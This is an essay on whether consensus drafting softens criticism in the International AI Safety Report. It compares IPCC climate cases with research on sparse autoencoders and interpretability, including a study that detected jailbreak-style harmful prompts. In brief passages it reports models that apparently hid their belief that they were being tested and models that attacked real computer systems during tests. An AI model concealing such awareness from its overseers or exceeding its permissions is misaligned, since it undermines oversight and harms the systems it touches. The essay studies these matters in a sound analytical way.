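No government can delete a finding from the *International AI Safety Report*, but a blunt finding can still be softened before publication. A writer may tone it down because a colleague works on the method it criticises, or because nobody has the week it would take to defend it. This is hard to show because readers see only the final wording. Arithmetic gives some idea of how strong the effect could be, and in a few cases in climate science, people have compared a consensus text with the evidence behind it. In AI safety, a useful test case is a research method that lost favour in 2025 with many of the people developing it.

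### The arithmetic of objections

Suppose the evidence supports the earlier example, "Lie detectors miss most lies told by models that know they are being tested," and each contributor has a 95 percent chance of accepting it unchanged. If every contributor has a veto and they decide independently, the chance that the sentence survives a group of n people is

P = 0.95ⁿ

If each contributor independently accepts 95 percent of blunt sentences, and a sentence stays only when everyone accepts it, a group of 20 would keep about 36 percent of them. A group of 100 would keep about 0.6 percent, or roughly one in 170.

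This estimate is too pessimistic because it assumes that contributors object independently. They read the same papers and talk to each other, so they tend to object to the same sentences. If all 100 shared a single opinion, the sentence would survive 95 percent of the time. Real groups are somewhere between full independence and full agreement.

A veto also blocks praise. If 5 percent of contributors disliked the sentence "Lie detectors catch nearly every lie", it would be blocked as often as a criticism that 5 percent disliked, so a veto alone makes a text vague without making it more favorable. It softens verdicts on failing approaches only if criticism attracts more objections than praise does. That seems likely, because people who build lie detectors will notice an unfair criticism of them, while undeserved praise harms nobody in particular. If each person accepts criticism 95 percent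 of the time and praise 99 percent of the time, a group of 20 will keep 36 percent of the criticism and 82 percent of the praise.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, the chair and writers can overrule objections. How much this helps depends on how often they are willing to do it.

| How the chair treats objections | Chance that the sentence survives 100 contributors |
|---|---|
| Gives way to every objection | 0.6% |
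| Gives way to half of them | 8% |
| Gives way to one in ten | 61% |
| Gives way only if at least ten people object | 97% |

On average five people will object to a sentence, and a chair who counts them can safely ignore the objections to most sentences. Even a stubborn chair is in a weaker position if he considers each objection separately. He will need the same contributors' help with other sections and with next year's edition, so giving way to one objection in ten may seem a small concession. Some objections will also be right, and changing the text in response to those makes it more accurate.

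None of these figures measures softening that happens before the first draft. A writer who expects an argument may say from the start that failing approaches "have limitations". Publishing the reviewers' comments, as the IPCC does, would not reveal this, because the reviewers would never have seen a harsher verdict.

### What happened in the climate reports

The best-known example of excessive caution is the IPCC's projection of sea level rise in its fourth assessment, published in 2007. It projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because models could not yet simulate it, although researchers had already seen some glaciers speed up. The IPCC disclosed the omission in its summary and warned that larger rises were possible, but a busy official probably remembered the 59-centimetre figure rather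 than the warning.

Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues criticised this treatment the same year in *The Limits of Consensus*, a Science article. They argued that seeking agreement draws policymakers' attention to the expected outcome and plays down extreme ones that experts cannot yet quantify. When the IPCC included an estimate for faster ice flow in 2013, its range for the highest-emission scenario reached 98 centimetres by 2100. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable because their scenarios and dates differ, but the omission clearly mattered.

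In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Oppenheimer and two colleagues made a broader claim. They compared earlier climate predictions with later observations and concluded that scientists had tended to underestimate the changes, a habit they called "erring on the side of least drama". They attributed it mainly to the scientific norms of restraint and scepticism, which lead researchers to ask for more evidence before accepting an alarming claim than a reassuring one. This would happen even in a committee that no government could influence. Oppenheimer co-wrote both papers, and both rely heavily on evidence from the ice sheets, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

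Governments were more obviously responsible for the cuts to the IPCC's 2014 summary on reducing emissions. At the approval meeting in Berlin, delegates removed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, estimated that they also deleted nearly three quarters of the summary's text on that subject. This is the clearest of the climate cases because the material stayed in the full report, where readers could see what the delegates had removed from the summary.

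Some evidence points the other way. The IPCC's 2007 volume on the effects of climate change wrongly warned that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. A Dutch government agency that checked the volume in 2010 found no errors that undermined its main conclusions, but noted that its summaries concentrated on negative effects. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues later compared 17 projections from past climate models with the warming that followed, and found that 14 were consistent with it after adjusting for differences between assumed and actual emissions. They saw no general tendency to predict too little warming or too much. Their study tested models rather than wording drafted by committees, but it suggests that Brysse and colleagues' examples are not typical of every climate prediction.

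The Berlin cuts are of little help in understanding the *International AI Safety Report*, because they depended on a veto that governments do not have there. Brysse and colleagues' explanation applies more easily, since it requires only that scientists be cautious. A reviewer of AI safety research who wanted to avoid drama would write that a safeguard "has limitations" rather than that it does not work. But Bengio and many of his contributors take the risks of AI very seriously, which may make them more willing to call the protections weak, and this could cancel out the caution.

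Sea level is also an easier subject to test because anyone can measure it later. There is no direct measure of whether a line of research has failed, so a test in AI safety has to start from a case where the people who know the method best have already said it failed.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a suitable test case. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers hoped that each number, or neuron, would stand for something recognisable, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each neuron.

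A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary, then rebuilds the original list from those entries. Google DeepMind trained some with about 131,000 entries. In a common version, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of entries in use)

where x is the original list, x̂ is the rebuilt one, and λ sets the penalty for using many entries. The first term keeps the rebuilt list accurate, and the second keeps it simple. If the method works, each entry should correspond to one readable concept, such as "legal language" or, ideally, "deception".

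Researchers have no list of a model's true concepts to compare the dictionary with. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test that avoided this problem. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already help with some simpler task. They chose the task of detecting prompts in which a user wants help to do harm.

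The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts, some of which used jailbreaks (tricks meant to get a model to ignore its safety training). It then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful, for instance because they quoted a dangerous request but only asked the model to repeat it in capital letters.

The team compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in machine learning. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The team expected it to do well on familiar prompts but thought sparse autoencoders might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

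Instead, the linear probe outperformed the detectors built from the autoencoders' dictionary entries. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts, 1.0 on 1,014 similar prompts it had not seen and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. A detector that used a single dictionary entry could not fit the training prompts. One that used about 20 entries could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe given rebuilt activations instead of the originals scored about 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts when the activations came from the original autoencoders, and 0.04 lower when they came from the retrained ones. Rebuilding the activations evidently lost some of the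 information about harmful intent.

The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in the training data. An entry that separated harmful from harmless prompts very well seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless training examples contained questions. The team corrected this, which also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had somewhat over-invested in them. They did not call the method useless, and this test was not their only reason for the decision. Other groups had got disappointing results when they used sparse autoencoders to steer models or remove dangerous knowledge. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported similar problems across many detection tasks, though they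 could not rule out that the method was useful elsewhere. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong, simpler method for comparison. They had "really wanted" the autoencoders to win, which makes the result more believable.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the DeepMind post and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. The two studies used different data, but their verdicts do not come from two separate groups.

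The disappointment contributed to a wider change. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their DeepMind team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer a network and towards solving particular safety problems. Anthropic's team had made a similar change by 3 December 2026, when Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it was concentrating on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

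Lindsey mentions that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but much of the argument is about urgency. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems silently, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic also needs to work out why its models attacked real computer systems during tests.

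Anthropic now has newer tools than sparse autoencoders for interpreting activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Using this method on Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. Yet Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* from June 2026 still described sparse autoencoders as "a valuable tool". A method can stop being central to a field and remain in everyday use, so a fair negative verdict on it has to be quite specific.

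### How the reviews treated the method

Scoring each passage from 0 to 4 makes the texts easier to compare. A passage gets 0 if it does not mention the approach, 1 if it only describes it, 2 if it notes limits, 3 if it states that the approach falls short, and 4 if it suggests that the approach should get less money or effort. The *International AI Safety Report* can't reasonably be expected to score 4, given its ban on recommendations.

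| Text | Date | Approach it judges | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gavin's editorial in the first Shallow Review | 2023 | Reverse-engineering networks | 4, with low confidence |
| *International AI Safety Report*, interim edition | May 2024 | Techniques for explaining outputs | 3 |
| Sharkey and colleagues | January 2025 | Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 2, perhaps 3 |
| Smith and colleagues | March 2025 | Sparse autoencoders | 4 |
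| Kantamneni and colleagues | 2025 | Sparse autoencoders | 3 |
| Shallow Review entry on pragmatic interpretability | December 2025 | Complete reverse-engineering | 1 |
| Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | Interpretability tools in general | 3 |
| Lindsey | December 2026 | Complete reverse-engineering | 4 |

The scores apply to particular passages, and another reader might move some of them by a point. The most debatable score is for *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of what interpretability researchers do not yet know how to do. It lists problems with sparse autoencoders (a list the DeepMind team later recommended to its own readers) and warns that current methods for splitting up a network lack solid theoretical foundations. This comes close to saying that the methods fall short, but describing their flaws as open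 problems also encourages more work on them.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* is blunter about interpretability than one would expect if consensus drafting softened verdicts. Bengio and colleagues say that current techniques for understanding how models produce their outputs are unreliable. They add that attempts to explain models' inner workings "require major simplifying assumptions" and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. In a table of safeguards, they write that interpretability and verification tools are "rarely competitive performance-wise in practice". The interim edition was about as harsh, so two more years of committee work do not seem to have softened the verdict.

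But neither the passage on explaining models nor the table names sparse autoencoders, so both would score 0 for the method itself. The table puts a "diverse family" of tools in one row. A minister could learn from it that interpretability is not yet dependable, but an official deciding which interpretability projects to fund would not learn that DeepMind had just lost confidence in sparse autoencoders, one of the most popular methods.

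Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) is even gentler. The entry describes researchers who use light tools on urgent problems "rather than pursuing complete mechanistic reverse-engineering", estimates their number at 30 to 60, and links to the post in which Nanda and colleagues explain their change of direction. It does not mention that the older goal had run into trouble, though a reader could work this out by following the link. Nobody had to negotiate the entry with a hundred experts or thirty governments, so its restraint must come from the decision to describe research rather than grade it.

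Sharkey and colleagues, by contrast, show that a large group of authors can agree on unflattering statements about its own methods. Their paper has at least 25 authors, from rival companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as universities and nonprofits. If each of 25 authors had accepted a blunt sentence independently with probability 0.95, all of them would have agreed only 28 percent of the time, yet the paper contains many such sentences. The authors' opinions were far from independent, though, because they were specialists writing about problems they wanted to solve. Admitting the problems may also have helped them argue for more research.

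### Other explanations for the silence

Timing alone explains the missing verdict in the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, whose writers finished in December 2024, three months before DeepMind published its results. It is a weaker explanation for the 2026 edition, which appeared eleven months after those results. That edition mentions the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge from late October 2025, so the writers were still adding material at least seven months after the DeepMind post.

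Specialists had noticed problems even earlier. Around 2024, in a forum comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq pointed out that replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model much worse at predicting text, as if it had been trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought many people outside interpretability did not realise this, partly because papers reported the drop in performance on a scale that made it look small. A rise in prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 is much more serious than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because error is far harder to reduce when it is already low. Information like this can take a long time to get from a comment thread into a report for governments.

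Ignorance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the same people worked on several of these texts. Stephen Casper, who was in the 2026 report's writing group, and Stella Biderman, who informally reviewed the report, both co-wrote the survey by Sharkey and colleagues, which a journal published in September 2025. At least two people involved in the report therefore knew about the method's problems, but they may not have worked on the interpretability passages.

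Limited space explains the absence of sparse autoencoders from the report's table better than consensus drafting does. Safeguards are only one of the report's subjects, and the table summarises 17 kinds of them in a few sentences each, so a paragraph about one interpretability method would have been out of proportion. The absence therefore does not show that anybody removed a criticism of sparse autoencoders.

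That table's format may soften verdicts more than any contributor did. Each of its 17 entries names a benefit and then a drawback. Content filters are "very effective", but some attacks defeat them. Watermarks help trace AI-generated material but can be removed or forged. Interpretability tools can give stronger assurance of safety but rarely perform well enough to compete. Each statement is reasonable, and the adjectives show some differences between safeguards. But a reader skimming the table will see 17 useful, imperfect methods and may not notice that some are in daily use while others have hardly worked outside a laboratory.

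A report for governments could also reasonably leave out negative results until the evidence is stronger. Smith and colleagues presented their results as informal notes that did not suit a paper. They tested one task, mostly on one model with 9 billion parameters, and wrote that no single negative result should change anyone's mind very much. By the summer of 2025, however, the study by Kantamneni and colleagues had passed peer review at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Only a very strict standard of evidence would then exclude a sentence such as "Several teams found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful or deceptive text."

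The explanation that best fits the report is that it is blunt about safeguards in general and becomes milder as the subject gets narrower. It states that developers cannot fully prevent their systems from performing "even well-known and overtly harmful actions", and concludes that current risk management techniques are "improving but insufficient". These severe judgments apply to every AI company, so no particular group has much reason to object. A sentence about sparse autoencoders would have singled out a method that people at several of the reviewing companies had spent years on.

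This is consistent with softening, but limited space would produce the same pattern, since a short text says more about safeguards in general than about any one method. The case of sparse autoencoders cannot separate the two explanations. It is also a single case, chosen because the method had disappointed people, which makes it weaker evidence.

A better test would start with about 20 approaches, some successful and some failing. Before drafting, the secretariat would ask each contributor to rate them privately on a common scale. After publication, people who had not seen the ratings would score the report's sentences about the same approaches. If the difference between the published score and the average private rating typically varied by about one point from approach to approach, 20 approaches would be enough to detect a general softening of half a point. Comparing the successful approaches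 with the failing ones would show whether drafting softened the verdicts on failures in particular or made all the verdicts vague. The secretariat could collect these ratings for the next edition with little more than an online form, though contributors might hesitate to criticize a colleague's method in writing, even privately.

### The neurons that turned out to be readable

A less cautious committee writing in 2023 would have had good evidence for calling the study of individual neurons a dead end. That year, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater had no idea what it did. A project at OpenAI found that about 1.7 percent of the neurons it studied were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because of results like these.

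Nick Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project, now thinks the field misread the evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Many of the apparently unrelated jobs turned out to be natural extensions of the main one. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy" and grew to also detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", a combination that looks arbitrary unless you have watched it develop.

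Cammarata also went back to the image model that had helped persuade the field. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but at least 99 percent were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same amount of training data and a network of the same size. He attributes the original problem to a poor architecture and weak tools rather than a general law about how networks store concepts. He also now believes that he and a colleague misinterpreted the circuit they had found, which introduced many people to superposition.

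A month later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provided independent support for part of this. Shone and Dunlap studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron, for example, fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects look unrelated from the inputs alone, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John".

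The new view could also be wrong. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis and warns that the 90 percent depends on where one draws the line between one job and two. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that a model could do nearly as well when it kept only its most active neurons at each step. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this kind of test on 23 open models and got a less encouraging result. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed at each step fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is readable, the whole model may be too big for anyone to follow.

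Money is also at stake, because Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November that OpenAI had talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a reason for a reviewer to wait for more groups to check the 90 percent figure, but not to dismiss the essay, especially as Shone and Dunlap did their research in a programme run by a competitor, Anthropic.

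The reversal does not strengthen the case for sparse autoencoders. If neurons are readable as they are, there is less need for a second network to untangle them, and the DeepMind team's suspicion that the field had over-invested looks more justified than it did in 2025. But the reversal does cast doubt on the broader conclusion some readers drew from the same results, that the inside of a network is too tangled for anyone to understand. The Anthropic team announced its turn away from complete explanations in the same season that Cammarata called the outlook for interpretability far better than he had feared. Both positions come from people with years of experience, and a consensus report that picked one in December 2026 would take a considerable risk.

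Readable neurons have not yet proved much more useful, either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tried them on safety tasks. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, but they were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text. A simple trained detector also beat the sparse autoencoders at DeepMind. A funder who mainly wants to catch harmful prompts could have relied on the comparison with trained detectors throughout, whichever theory of neurons was in favour.

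The wording of a negative verdict therefore matters. "Networks cannot be understood neuron by neuron" was a fair summary of expert opinion in 2023 and now looks doubtful, while "In this small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on our scale" is still true. Similarly, a negative verdict on sparse autoencoders that names the task, the model and the simpler method that won should remain accurate even if somebody builds a much better autoencoder next year. A committee would also find it easier to accept, because an objector would have to dispute the experiment.
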